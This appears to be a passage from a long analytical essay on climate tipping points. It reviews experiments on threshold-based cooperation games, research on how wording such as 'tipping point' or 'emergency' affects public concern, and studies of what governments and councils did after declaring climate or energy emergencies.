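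This strongly supports the theory's main prediction, but the players did not behave exactly as the theory predicts. They should have bought nothing beyond the dividing line, but they bought between 77 and 117 chips on average, partly because the first ten were so cheap. Barrett and Dannenberg also did not test any range between 10 and 20 chips, so it is unclear whether cooperation breaks down at 15.8 or fades gradually.

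### Repeated rounds and early warnings

Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues found a similar pattern in another threshold game. Every group succeeded when the players knew the threshold, and uncertainty about it generally made the results worse. Groups did worst when players did not even know how likely each possible threshold was. Groups coped better if members showed early on that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

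Scientists hope that early warning signals will narrow the uncertainty as a tipping point approaches. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested how people might respond to such signals. They gave 240 people $40 each and had them play ten rounds in groups of six, with proposals and pledges in rounds 1 and 6. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of those groups unexpectedly received a warning before round 6 that narrowed the range.

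With a known threshold, the average chance of avoiding the loss was 90 per cent. It was 42 per cent for groups that stayed uncertain throughout, 38 per cent for those whose range narrowed to $84–156, and 61 per cent for those whose range narrowed to $108–132. The narrower range clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. Its effect on the chance of avoiding the loss was not statistically significant, and with only ten groups per treatment, only a very large effect would have been detectable.

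Most of the fall in success from 90 to 42 per cent seems to have come from the odds the groups faced, though Hurlstone and colleagues take it as evidence that uncertainty undermines cooperation. The threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, so a group could be certain of reaching it only by giving everything it had. The paper's own calculations put the best total for the group as a whole at about $107, which gave only a 44 per cent chance of success. The groups gave $101 on average, far above the $11 expected from self-interested players, although contributions did drop in the later rounds.

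The groups with the narrow warning made a different mistake. They gave an average of $124, when $132 would have removed the risk. An extra $2 from each player would have been more than enough, but only two of the ten groups reached $132. Many groups seem to have aimed at the middle of the range, which left them with about an even chance of disaster. Negotiators who treat the best estimate of a climate threshold as a safe limit would make the same mistake.

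### Other recent versions

Communication may matter less than Barrett thought. In *Cooperative climate action under background risk* (Luo, de Boer and colleagues, 2025), 15 of 17 groups reached the target in a version of Milinski's game without communication. Groups that failed were certain to lose 90 per cent of their remaining money, instead of having a 90 per cent chance of losing all of it. The contributions also bought real European emission certificates, which may have made students more generous. When the experimenters added an unrelated 20 per cent risk of losing everything, meant to represent wars or pandemics, the success rate stayed the same.

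Talking still seems to help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, a 2020 experiment, found that groups did better when players could share how they felt and what they expected, even when the players came from different cultures. Committed free riders ignored the messages, but cooperative players became less likely to give up when their group fell behind.

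In an earlier game by Milinski and colleagues that Hurlstone's team describes, groups were modestly more likely to reach the final threshold if they also had to reach an interim one by the middle of the game. Their contributions peaked before the interim deadline, dropped sharply after it and then recovered. This gives some support to setting interim dates for a distant goal. However, the players lost money if they missed the interim threshold, while governments usually don't lose money when they miss dates they set themselves.

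Other researchers have let players find out where the threshold is. In Stangenberg and Xu's *You Know, So I Know!* (2025), the success rate rose by 12 percentage points when players could acquire private information about an uncertain threshold, and by another 11 points when they could also see whether others had acquired it.

*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) studied the same choice in a mathematical model in which individuals copy strategies that have worked well for others. Information made groups more successful when it was cheap but less successful when it was expensive. False information also lowered success, especially when it came from well-connected individuals. The paper's introduction lists the spread of AI among the problems of this kind, although any threshold for AI is even harder to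 locate than those in the climate.

### From students to states

The games are good evidence about incentives because the experimenters control what everyone knows and stands to lose. A player knows the exact range of possible thresholds and loses money within the hour. Governments have only wide estimates of real climate thresholds, based partly on judgement, which is closer to the condition in which Dannenberg and colleagues found the worst results. Much of the harm from melting ice would also fall on people not yet born. An ice sheet may survive a temporary overshoot, whereas a group that ends one chip short in these games has lost.

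States also differ in size, which may make cooperation easier. In the arithmetic example, a player's decision depends on its own loss compared with the cost of a unit, so a country with ten times as much to lose would contribute under ten times as much uncertainty. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* (2023) similarly argues that China and the United States each have a selfish reason to cut their own emissions if the world cannot stay below a threshold without them and each is confident that enough others will act.

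Differences in wealth lead to disputes about who should pay. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a game in which the computer made three players contribute heavily in the first three rounds while the other three kept their money, leaving them richer. The richer players kept giving much less, but groups succeeded far more often when players could make pledges, because the rich could then signal that they would make up the shortfall. Groups can also succeed without dividing the effort fairly. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a 2018 experiment with starting sums from €20 to €60, found that groups shared the effort unjustly, and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) found that poor players contributed disproportionately.

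Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in actual climate negotiations. Countries agreed in Copenhagen in 2009 to keep warming below 2 °C and then pledged cuts that were too small to do it, much as the students proposed a total and then paid in less. This resemblance does not show that uncertainty about the threshold caused the small pledges. Governments also pledge too little because of elections, powerful industries and the cost of the cuts, and might do so even if they knew the threshold exactly.

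An agreed limit cannot simply replace a known threshold. The 1.5 °C limit is well known, but no sudden loss occurs at 1.51 °C, so countries that exceed the limit don't face the penalty that made the students cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg suspect that negotiators wanted science to supply a threshold because nobody would believe in one chosen by politicians. An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. In another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, cited by Hurlstone and colleagues, groups cooperated more when facing an uncertain threshold than when facing only gradual harm.

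Unlike the players in these games, states can also punish one another. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore recommend building a penalty into the treaty. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside it. Once enough countries had joined, staying out cost more than joining, so governments had a reason to take part whether or not they knew where any natural threshold lay. Barrett and Dannenberg concede that climate change is more complex, but they expect such trade measures to work better than relying on fear of a catastrophe alone.

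## Survey experiments on tipping-point and emergency wording

Players in the threshold games knew the threshold was real because the experimenters had written it into the rules. Most people only read or hear about climate thresholds in news stories and speeches. Researchers can test the effect of the wording by giving different texts to randomly chosen groups and then asking everyone the same questions.

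Most of the effects these experiments have found are small. Cohen's d puts them in a common unit by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

### Gradual and abrupt forecasts

The experiment that Kopp and colleagues cited in their case against tipping-point language was a German online study of 381 people in four groups, run in June and July 2020. One group read that unchanged emissions would raise temperatures at a constant rate, and watched a straight line appear across a graph. Another read that the climate would change abruptly once warming passed certain thresholds, called tipping points, and watched a line that grew steeper. The third group read a general warning without a forecast, and the fourth read nothing.

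The text about thresholds led readers to rate abrupt changes as more likely, at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.8 among those who saw the straight line (d = 0.54). But they did not consider climate change a greater risk or find it more catastrophic or upsetting, and they felt no less able to do something about it.

The researchers calculated that their results on perceived risk were about 80 times as likely if the texts made no difference as if they did. That ratio depends on the size of effect expected, and with only about 95 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small one. The participants were mostly women and graduates who already felt strongly about climate change. Their average rating for negative feelings was 6.3 out of 7, which left little room for any text to raise it. The text also named no ice sheet or forest and gave no dates, so readers could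 accept that change would be abrupt without learning why it mattered.

Participants could promise part of a possible €50 lottery prize to an environmental group. Those who had read either forecast offered about €7 more than those who had read nothing, and the threshold made no difference to the amount. The researchers had not set out to test this, so the result is only weak evidence that a definite forecast encourages giving.

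Nadeau and colleagues used longer texts and a larger sample of 851 Norwegian adults, whom a polling company surveyed in October and November 2022. Half spent two or three minutes reading about tipping points, including how they can be abrupt and irreversible and how one could set off another. The rest read a text of similar length about climate change in general. Everyone rated their concern on a five-point scale before and after reading.

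The general text left average concern unchanged, while the tipping-point text raised it by 0.09 points. Afterwards the two groups differed by d = 0.14, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.27. About half of that gap existed before participants read the texts, and adjusting for it reduced the effect to 0.08. Most of the change came from people who had already agreed that they were concerned and now agreed completely.

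The German and Norwegian results are compatible. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 2,450 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.08. Asking people the same questions twice gave the Norwegian experiment some extra precision, but it may also have made them less willing to change their answers, since people like to seem consistent. Together, the two experiments suggest that a short text about tipping points has little or no effect on concern beyond that of an ordinary text about climate change.

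More vivid presentations have had mixed results. The 2004 film *The Day After Tomorrow* shows a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation freezing the northern hemisphere. *Public perceptions of climate tipping points* (Bellamy, 2023) describes a study of 404 cinemagoers who were more concerned about climate change after seeing the film, but thought abrupt changes were less likely and further off than they had before. The film may have had this second effect because its version of abrupt change was so far-fetched. In a more recent study that Nadeau and colleagues discuss, scientists and campaigners involved in the climate talks played a negotiation game about tipping points. Their ratings of the risk did not rise significantly, possibly because they were already close to the top of the scale, but their comments suggested greater concern.

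### What people already know about tipping points

A short text may have had little effect in Norway because most readers knew little about tipping points. Before the experiment, 29 per cent of the participants said they had never heard of climate tipping points. Only 13 per cent could give a correct example or describe a correct feature, and Nadeau and colleagues think fewer had usable knowledge, because the marking was lenient. Nearly all the examples concerned melting ice. One person mentioned coral reefs, and only seven mentioned ocean or air currents, even though a collapse of the AMOC would hit Norway hard.

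The British public seems better informed, at least when given examples. Bellamy showed a representative sample of 1,773 Britons a list of ten tipping points and asked which they had heard of. About a quarter had heard of none. The best known, recognised by 58 per cent, was the loss of Arctic sea ice, which most specialists no longer regard as a tipping point. Only 20 per cent had heard of a slowdown in the Atlantic circulation. Recognising an item on a list is easier than thinking of one, so the two countries may differ less than they appear to.

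Bellamy also asked how effectively humanity would respond. For climate change in general, 29 per cent expected an effective response, but only 20 per cent did for tipping points. Much of this difference reflects uncertainty rather than fatalism, since the share who did not know was 5 points higher for tipping points, while the share expecting an ineffective response was only 3 points higher, at 49 per cent compared with 46. Everyone in the survey had just read about tipping points, so the results cannot show whether reading about them lowered people's hopes for climate policy as a whole.

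After seeing the list, a majority of respondents supported each of Bellamy's six options, from energy efficiency (83 per cent) to reflecting sunlight away from the Earth (56 per cent). The survey had no similar group who had not read about tipping points, so the 56 per cent does not confirm the worry that fear of tipping points makes geoengineering acceptable. Geoengineering was also the least popular option.

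*An Up-HILL Battle*, a July 2026 preprint by Macneill, Martin and colleagues, examines how people interpret the terms. The researchers held four focus groups with 29 staff of the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, many of whom were not scientists. Eight small teams tried to pair the dictionary and scientific definitions of six terms, using cards that did not show the terms themselves. Four teams matched the two definitions of "tipping point", only one matched those of "collapse", and none matched those of "shutdown". Researchers often use the last two words for the AMOC.

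The participants also wrote down what each term meant to them. For "tipping point", they most often wrote "point of no return" or "irreversible". This is close to the dictionary definition on the cards, a time at which a change can no longer be stopped. It differs from the IPCC's definition, under which a change may be abrupt but reversible, and it does not allow for an overshoot. Someone who understands the term in this everyday sense will take "we have passed a tipping point" to mean that it is too late.

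Macneill and colleagues also ran workshops with 16 and then 20 people whose work supports climate policy in the British government, and interviewed four of them. These officials wanted consistent terms that would prompt a proportionate response. They found it hard to know how to respond to dramatic language when they weren't told how strong the evidence was. The Met Office team has since replaced the label "high-impact, low-likelihood" with "High-Impact Climate Possibilities", partly because readers interpret "likelihood" very differently and partly because scientists often cannot calculate a likelihood.

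The focus groups can reveal misunderstandings but not how common they are. The participants were volunteers at a weather service, and they saw most of the terms outside a sentence, which might have made them clearer. Macneill and colleagues also write that there is no evidence that tipping-point communication raises perceived risk, but the Norwegian experiment they cite found a very small rise.

### "Emergency", "crisis" or plain "climate change"

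In 2019 the *Guardian* told its journalists to prefer "climate emergency, crisis or breakdown" to "climate change". The following year two American researchers, Feldman and Hart, tested whether such words affect readers. In *Upping the ante?* (2021), they showed 2,333 people fictitious news posts on Twitter that appeared to come from the Associated Press. The posts used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency" and described damage such as wildfires, action such as state climate plans, or both.

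The choice of term had no effect on any of the five measures of engagement listed in Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021): fear, hope, belief that people can solve the problem together, support for policies, and intended political action. However, "climate emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and less newsworthy than "climate change" did. Grist suggested this might be because the phrase can sound alarmist.

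The subject of the posts mattered more than the terms they used. People who read about damage felt more fear, less hope and less confidence in collective action than people who read about solutions. The word "crisis" did not make readers feel more powerless. The New Statesman (2021) used the study to support a campaigner's warning that crisis messaging creates "a state of panic and powerlessness", but the study supports that warning only for news about damage.

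Earlier, smaller experiments had found that "crisis" could backfire. According to Grist, American researchers found in 2013 that college students who read about a "climate crisis" were the least concerned of any group, while those who read about "climate disruption" were the most concerned. In Taiwan in 2020, the crisis label backfired among conservatives. Feldman and Hart found neither pattern. The new terms had become ordinary by the time of their study, which may be why they had so little effect. By one count, people used "climate emergency" 76 times as often in 2021 as in 2018.

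For *Should We Change the Term We Use for “Climate Change”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra (2024) ran a larger test with 5,137 US residents. Each person answered questions about one of five terms: "climate change", "global warming", "climate crisis", "climate emergency" or "climate justice". "Climate change" and "global warming" caused the most concern and "climate justice" the least, with "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" in between. Neither "crisis" nor "emergency" made the problem seem more urgent than the older terms did. The wording had less effect on people's willingness to support climate policies or eat less red meat, though "climate justice" again drew the lowest support.

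Political outlook affected concern, urgency and policy support more than terminology did, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Legal Planet's *A crisis in climate communications* (2025).

Bruine de Bruin and colleagues think familiarity explains the ranking, because people who did not know a term were generally less likely to express concern or support. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary familiarity separately. Unlike the other terms, "climate justice" refers to the unequal burden that warming places on poor people, so its low scores may reflect disagreement as well as confusion. In The Conversation's *If You Want Americans to Pay Attention to Climate Change* (2024), the researchers advised people to avoid "overheated language". Their results show that "emergency" conveys no more urgency than "climate change" and arouses somewhat less concern, but not that using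 it does any serious harm.

The result also seems to hold outside the United States. In an experiment by Danielle Goldwert and colleagues, reported in The Psychologist, 6,132 people in 63 countries read a definition of climate change under one of eight names, including "the climate emergency", "global heating" and "carbon pollution". About three quarters said they were willing to take action, whichever name they had read.

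Calling climate change an emergency therefore does not, by itself, make people feel it is urgent. The evidence for this is fairly strong, because three experiments with more than 13,000 people in total found the same result. But they tested a single phrase, and an argument for why time is short could have a different effect.

### How much any short message does

The weak results for tipping points and emergencies are less surprising beside those for other climate messages. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared 11 of them among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Experts in behavioural science had proposed the messages, and a control group read a passage of literature instead. One message set out the consequences of climate change in the "doom and gloom" style, to arouse negative emotions. Another made climate change feel closer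 by having people think about its effects in their own region. These were the results for belief and policy support on scales of 0 to 100, for the percentage of people willing to share climate information on social media, and for a tree-planting task:

| Outcome | Most effective message | Effect of the gloomy message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making its effects feel close (+2.3 points) | No clear effect |
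| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation (+2.6 points) | No clear effect overall, but lower support among people who doubted climate change |
| Willingness to share information | The gloomy message (+12.1 points) | +12.1 points |
| Trees planted | None beat the control group | Fewer trees |

In the tree-planting task, participants could search up to eight pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed. People who had read the gloomy message completed fewer pages than the control group. In *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here's How to Stimulate Climate Action*, a Scientific American opinion piece about the experiment, members of the team suggested that individual efforts may seem futile when the stakes are so large.

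The time the messages took is probably a better explanation. Tree planting also fell after three other messages, including an appeal to work together that was not gloomy. The messages that reduced planting took the longest to complete, so people may have run out of patience with the survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for completion time, some of the reductions remained, but five of the other messages appeared to increase planting. The tree result is therefore weak evidence that alarm makes people give up.

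The increase in sharing is much clearer, and it helps explain why alarming claims spread so easily. If frightening messages make people keener to share climate information but no more supportive of climate policies, a slogan can become famous without persuading anyone. But the experiment measured what people said they would share, and sharing takes far less effort than most climate action. The gloomy message also described bad consequences in general, so the experiment did not test whether mentioning a threshold or a deadline adds to the effect.

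In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited climate messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. The journal had accepted their plan before they collected the data, so they could not choose which results to emphasise afterwards. Six messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points and worked about equally well on supporters of either party. None increased donations to environmental causes.

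The text about tipping points in Norway produced a rise of 0.09 on a scale from 1 to 5. This is about 2 per cent of the scale's length, which is within the range that Voelkel and colleagues found for successful messages. The rise was measured against another climate text rather than no message at all. The estimate is too uncertain to show that tipping points are a good way to raise concern, but it gives no reason to think they are an unusually bad one.

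Experience is a poor guide to which messages work. Vlasceanu and colleagues describe a forecasting exercise in which academics and members of the public tried to predict the results for the American participants. The academics did better than the public on beliefs and policy support, but neither group could accurately predict the effect on tree planting. This is a reason to be equally cautious about Lenton's statement that, in his experience, talk of tipping points helps people understand the risks and his critics' claim that it causes despair.

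### Warnings that do not come true

When a warning does not come true, people can also lose trust in later ones, which is called the false alarm effect. Kopp and colleagues fear that this will happen if the world passes 1.5 °C without any obvious change.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, studied the effect in a game about icy roads. Their 354 participants, all psychology students at the University of Washington, decided each day whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Salting therefore made sense whenever the chance of freezing was above 20 per cent, so even perfect advice would produce many false alarms.

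According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), a press release from the journal's publisher, the computer advised salting 45 times at the normal level, and 29 of those were false alarms (64 per cent). It advised another group to salt 56 times, with 38 false alarms (68 per cent). The students who received more false alarms trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and earned less money. LeClerc and Joslyn described the effect as moderate and called false alarms a "subtle" influence on whether people heed warnings.

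Following all 11 extra warnings would have cost $11,000 and avoided only $10,000 in penalties, because only two of them came before a freezing night. The students could not tell these warnings from the useful ones. However, a slightly lower rate of false alarms than normal did not make people significantly more willing to follow the advice, and a very low rate led to worse decisions, presumably because the computer then failed to warn of some freezing nights.

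Telling people the probability of freezing helped more than reducing the number of false alarms. A second experiment, *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, also found that the false alarm effect was stronger for flat recommendations than for probabilities, because the recommendations implied a certainty that did not exist. Someone told there is a 30 per cent chance of frost has less reason to feel misled by a mild night. Neither the slogan about 12 years to save the planet nor most newspaper reports on climate tipping points gave a probability.

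These games support the idea that failed warnings reduce trust, but they can't show how much trust people would lose after a missed climate deadline. The students received dozens of warnings, whereas a single climate deadline may take a decade to arrive, by which time many people will have forgotten who set it. The road-salting results also don't apply directly to a correct warning about an ice sheet, which can look like a false alarm for years.

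### One more reading of a familiar warning

Nearly all these experiments measured what people said within minutes of reading something short, whereas campaigners repeat "climate emergency" for years, hoping it will become the normal way to talk about the subject. Axios reports that Feldman and Hart left open whether long exposure would build support or cause some people to lose interest. A gain of 2 points would matter if it lasted and grew with repetition, but not if it faded by the next day.

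Years of news coverage also affect the control groups. An American who read a post about "climate change" in 2020 had probably seen the phrase "climate crisis" many times before, so the experiment measured only the effect of one more exposure. Campaigners want to know how a society that talks about an emergency differs from one that doesn't, and the experiment could not test that.

Many participants in the 63-country experiment also already believed in climate change, with average belief at 86 out of 100. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that several messages increased belief most among people who were unsure, so the average effect across all participants can understate the effect on this group. But most messages increased support for policies only among people who already believed in climate change at least moderately.

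Researchers have seldom measured the political activity that emergency campaigners are trying to start. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) have begun to do so in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, which tests how messages affect public, political and financial advocacy. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that the study compared 17 approaches among 31,324 US residents. In *The Effects of Communication about Climate Tipping Points on Collective Climate Action*, Cole and Constantino (2023) registered a plan to test a mock news article about tipping points. They planned to measure its effect on readers' emotions, support for policies and willingness to give up civil liberties, the last of which is the danger that scholars of securitisation worry about most.

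Average responses from the public could also hide a warning's effect on the people who matter most. Suppose a warning leaves 999 readers unmoved and leads one to organise a protest that changes a city's policy. A survey of those 1,000 people would record no effect. Officials are another small but influential group. British officials in the Met Office workshops gave their opinions of the terms, but nobody tested whether the terms changed a decision. Besides using the word, a council that declares a climate emergency makes a public commitment that voters and campaigners can hold it to.

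## What governments did after declaring a climate emergency

On 1 May 2019 the British House of Commons approved, without a vote, a Labour opposition motion declaring "an environment and climate emergency". The motion had no legal effect, so ministers gained no new powers or money and could ignore what MPs had asked for. A separate law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, allows ministers to make temporary regulations in an emergency, but nobody invoked it.

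The MPs asked for, among other things, a target of net zero emissions before 2050. Within two months Parliament had replaced its old target, an 80 per cent cut by 2050, with net zero by 2050. The motion may have made the new target easier to pass, but the process had started before it. In October 2018 ministers had asked their official advisers, the Climate Change Committee, about a date for net zero, and the committee published its recommendation the day after the debate.

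### Declarations that carry legal powers

Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, used a power in the city's code to declare a local emergency on 29 November 2026. She did so because of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that often brings heavy winter rain to southern California, and forecasters expected a dangerous storm within two days. According to the mayor's office in *Mayor Bass Signs Local Emergency Declaration, Urges Angelenos to Work From Home*, the fire department moved rescue teams into position and outreach workers offered hotel vouchers to homeless people near waterways. The city also warned people near recently burned hillsides to be ready to leave.

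In *Declaration of Local Emergency*, Bass (2025) had earlier used the same section of the code to respond to a series of storms that December. She activated the city's emergency organisation and ordered departments to assess damage and costs. She also asked the governor to waive regulations that might slow the response and to make state disaster aid available.

Councilmember Harris-Dawson (2026) summarized the limits of this power in a motion. The mayor can declare an emergency when an incident exceeds, or is likely to exceed, what normal city services can handle. The council must then approve or reject the declaration and reconsider it at least every 30 days, or it lapses. Harris-Dawson wanted to extend this period to as much as 60 days, because a long council recess could end an emergency by accident. The El Niño declaration was due to go before the council on 4 December, according to CivicFM's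 *Votes on ratifying the Mayor's Declaration of Emergency of November 29, 2026* (2026).

Neighbouring Santa Monica had declared its own El Niño emergency several weeks earlier. Hall (2026) reported in *Santa Monica Prepares for 'Super El Niño' with Emergency Declaration* that the city did this to buy emergency supplies and equipment quickly.

Both cities acted on forecasts, which shows that a legal emergency can cover a harm that has not yet happened. But they expected the harm within days or months, they knew what they wanted to buy or deploy, and the danger would pass with the season. Climate change as a whole meets none of these conditions for a city government.

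Los Angeles also has a Climate Emergency Mobilization Office, which has much less power. In the spring of 2025, with the city about $1 billion short, Mayor Karen Bass proposed closing the office and dismissing its five staff. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Climate change is cooking Los Angeles. Does Karen Bass care?* (2025) called the plan short-sighted. LAist reported that the final budget kept the office. In June 2026 the council asked for a report on the action plan for the office's new leadership, according to the Los Angeles City Council's *Adopted Budget Recommendation* (2026).

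### An emergency for fossil fuels

The most far-reaching use of emergency law in this field has been to produce more fossil fuel. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump declared a national energy emergency. He cited high prices and inadequate supply, and said the shortage would soon get much worse because of the energy needed "to power the next generation of technology". He ordered agencies to use any lawful emergency authority to speed up energy projects, but the order's definition of energy left out wind, solar and electricity storage.

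Kranz (2026), in *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court*, explains that the National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency or require a president to make any particular findings. A declaration expires after a year unless the president renews it, and in practice Congress can end one only with enough votes to override a veto. Trump renewed his energy emergency in January 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy*, 2026).

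A declaration under the act can make available about 150 provisions in other laws, many of which have their own conditions, but it grants no specific powers itself. It also shows agencies what the president wants. In April 2025 the Interior Department announced that it would complete its shorter environmental reviews of energy projects in about 14 days instead of up to a year, and full environmental impact statements in about 28 days instead of two years.

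The department approved reopening and expanding a uranium mine in Utah 11 days after announcing a fast-track review. It published no draft and did not ask for public comment, and local tribes had one week to respond. It prepared the impact statement for a Wyoming coal mine expansion in 28 days. That expansion will let the company extract more than 9 million tons of federal coal. People near the mines had little time to object, as Holmes McHugh and her colleagues had warned could happen in an emergency, although this emergency was about energy supply and not the climate.

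The Energy Department used another law, the Federal Power Act, to keep old power stations running. Its first order came on 23 May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close. Each order lasts at most 90 days, and the department kept issuing new ones. The department cited Trump's declaration in its orders, though it did not need the declaration to issue them.

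A federal appeals court ruled against the Campbell order on 11 September 2026. According to PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026), the three judges agreed there was no real emergency under the act, which they called "a narrow, last-resort backstop". Keeping the plant open had cost about $259 million by then. The Energy Department said its orders had prevented blackouts and probably saved hundreds of lives during severe winter storms, when the plant supplied over 650 megawatts every day for nearly two weeks. That may be a good reason to have spare power in winter, but the owner had announced the closure four years in advance, and the judges thought the states were responsible for planning for it.

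The ruling left the national emergency in place. Fifteen states are challenging the emergency in another case. The administration wanted the judge to dismiss their claims of harm as speculative, Farah (2026) reported in *Blue states urge court not to end lawsuit against Trump energy emergency*. The judge said at a hearing that courts have no settled way to deal with one order that leads to hundreds of separate agency decisions, according to Law360's *States' Suit Over Trump Energy EO Sparks Broader Questions*.

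Kranz objects that many of these measures do not fit an emergency because they have no natural end or will produce energy only years from now. Opponents could raise the same objection to much of what climate campaigners want a government to do. Some campaigners had urged President Biden to declare a national climate emergency under the same act. If he had, the next president could have ended it on his first day.

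### What councils wrote in their declarations

Most climate emergency declarations come from local councils and, like the House of Commons motion, confer no emergency powers. Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues read 300 declarations from 24 countries to find out why councils made them and what they intended to do. The sample included every declaration in the campaign archive from countries with fewer than 25 declarations, and 152 from larger towns and cities in the six countries with the most.

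Councils most often explained their declarations by referring to international policy, such as the Paris Agreement, which a third mentioned. About a quarter cited the council's history of environmental work, and 22 per cent cited pressure from citizens and environmental groups. Only 9 per cent mentioned damage the area had already suffered from climate change. In the German town of Villingen-Schwenningen, officials recommended a declaration because it "would not hurt".

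Few of the declarations contained practical commitments:

| Commitment in the declaration | Share of 300 declarations |
|---|---|
| Write a climate, transport or city plan | 19% |
| Consider the climate when assessing new policies and developments | 9% |
| Set a specific target for the city | 9% |
| Create a committee or other body | 8% |
| Restrict the council's future decisions | 7% |
| Find or request money | 3% |
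| Withdraw investments from fossil fuels | 2% |

Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues concluded that most cities had not gone much beyond their existing plans. They also found no sign of the authoritarian measures that scholars of securitisation worry about. The councils mostly proposed consultation, education and talks with other levels of government. But the researchers read statements of intent, and councils may have done either more or less than they proposed.

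British declarations were more specific. Harvey-Scholes (2019) reviewed 237 of them in *Climate Emergency Declarations Accelerating Decarbonisation*, written for a research group at the University of Exeter less than a year after the first wave began. He found that 159 set a deadline for cutting emissions to zero or close to it, usually 2030, and 212 ordered a climate action plan or a report on what to do. Both proportions are far higher than in the 24-country study. The two studies covered different places and may have counted commitments differently, so the comparison does not show that British councils were more serious. But almost none of these councils had previously set a firm date for reaching zero carbon, and no law required them to.

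Some deadlines covered all emissions in the council's area, and others covered only those from the council's own buildings, vehicles and services. Harvey-Scholes found, using figures for 114 authorities, that a council's own activities generally produce less than 5 per cent of the emissions in its area. A council can influence some of the rest through planning, buses and waste collection, but it does not control the electricity grid, major roads, or most of its residents' heating and travel.

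Councils knew this, and 134 of the 237 had asked central government to act, mainly by giving councils more powers and resources. Susan Rennie, then the mayor of Darebin, where the movement began, wrote for SBS that Australian councils have very few ways to cut emissions on a large scale and need state and federal governments to lead.

Howarth, Lane and Fankhauser (2021), in *What next for local government climate emergency declarations*, interviewed experts and practitioners in London about how declarations came about. Some councils declared an emergency under pressure from residents or higher levels of government, while others followed the lead of higher authorities or neighbouring councils. Interviewees saw declarations as statements of intent, political gestures and ways to stimulate local action, often all at once. Howarth and her colleagues were concerned that declarations made emissions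 seem like a local responsibility without anyone asking whether a borough could do much about a slow, global problem.

A declaration of this kind can still be useful as a request for help, because hundreds of councils asking for the same powers are harder for a government to ignore than one. But a resident who hears that the council has declared an emergency and will reach net zero by 2030 may reasonably think the council has the means to do so.

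### What the councils did next

By the end of 2022, 39 of the 79 councils in Victoria, the Australian state where Darebin lies, had declared a climate emergency. *Climate emergency declarations by local governments – what comes next?* (2025) examined their declarations and the action plans that followed for "transformative action", which it defined by five elements: cutting emissions and adapting to climate change; working with other councils and across departments; protecting biodiversity; recognising the knowledge and aspirations of Aboriginal peoples; and considering justice and equity.

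According to a summary by Climate Emergency Declaration, 34 of the 39 councils wrote a dedicated climate plan after declaring a climate emergency. Of the 38 plans analysed, 30 mentioned all five elements at least once. Most plans were strong on emissions and adaptation but often mentioned the other elements only briefly.

Most of these councils followed their declaration with a plan, which is more than critics who see declarations as empty gestures might expect. But a single reference to equity was enough to count towards the 30, and the count doesn't measure whether councils carried out their plans. The definition is also debatable, since a council could meet it with a well-written document and no budget, but would fall short if it replaced all its gas heating and never mentioned biodiversity.

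Another study of Victorian councils, *Implications of declaration of climate emergency on Australian local government policy* (2025), used a large language model to find and interpret relevant passages in policy documents. It concluded that declarations influence policy and are more than symbolic, though councils needed to pay more attention to equity. This supports the view that councils changed their written policies, but it does not show whether their spending or emissions changed.

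Hölscher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Crisis as catalyst* that researchers should judge declarations by their wider effects on institutions as well as by progress on policy. One such effect is whether a city becomes better able to make large changes. These effects could be important, since a new committee or a trained official can outlast a particular plan. They are also harder to observe, and an evaluator who accepts any institutional change as success will seldom find a failure. The new capacity eventually has to lower emissions or improve protection from floods and heat.

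### Why cause is hard to establish

The studies by Ruiz-Campillo, Harvey-Scholes and Howarth, and the study of 39 Victorian councils, looked only at councils that had declared an emergency or at the people who promoted declarations. None compared emissions or spending in places that declared an emergency with those in similar places that did not, which would be the obvious test of whether declarations made a difference.

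Simply comparing councils that declared an emergency with those that didn't would be misleading, because ambitious councils tended to declare first. *Australian local governments and climate emergency declarations* (Chou 2021) describes the declaring councils as reaffirming their longstanding leadership on climate. In Victoria, 38 of the 39 declaring councils belonged to regional alliances that help councils plan for climate change, so the alliances, rather than the declarations, could account for many of the councils' climate plans.

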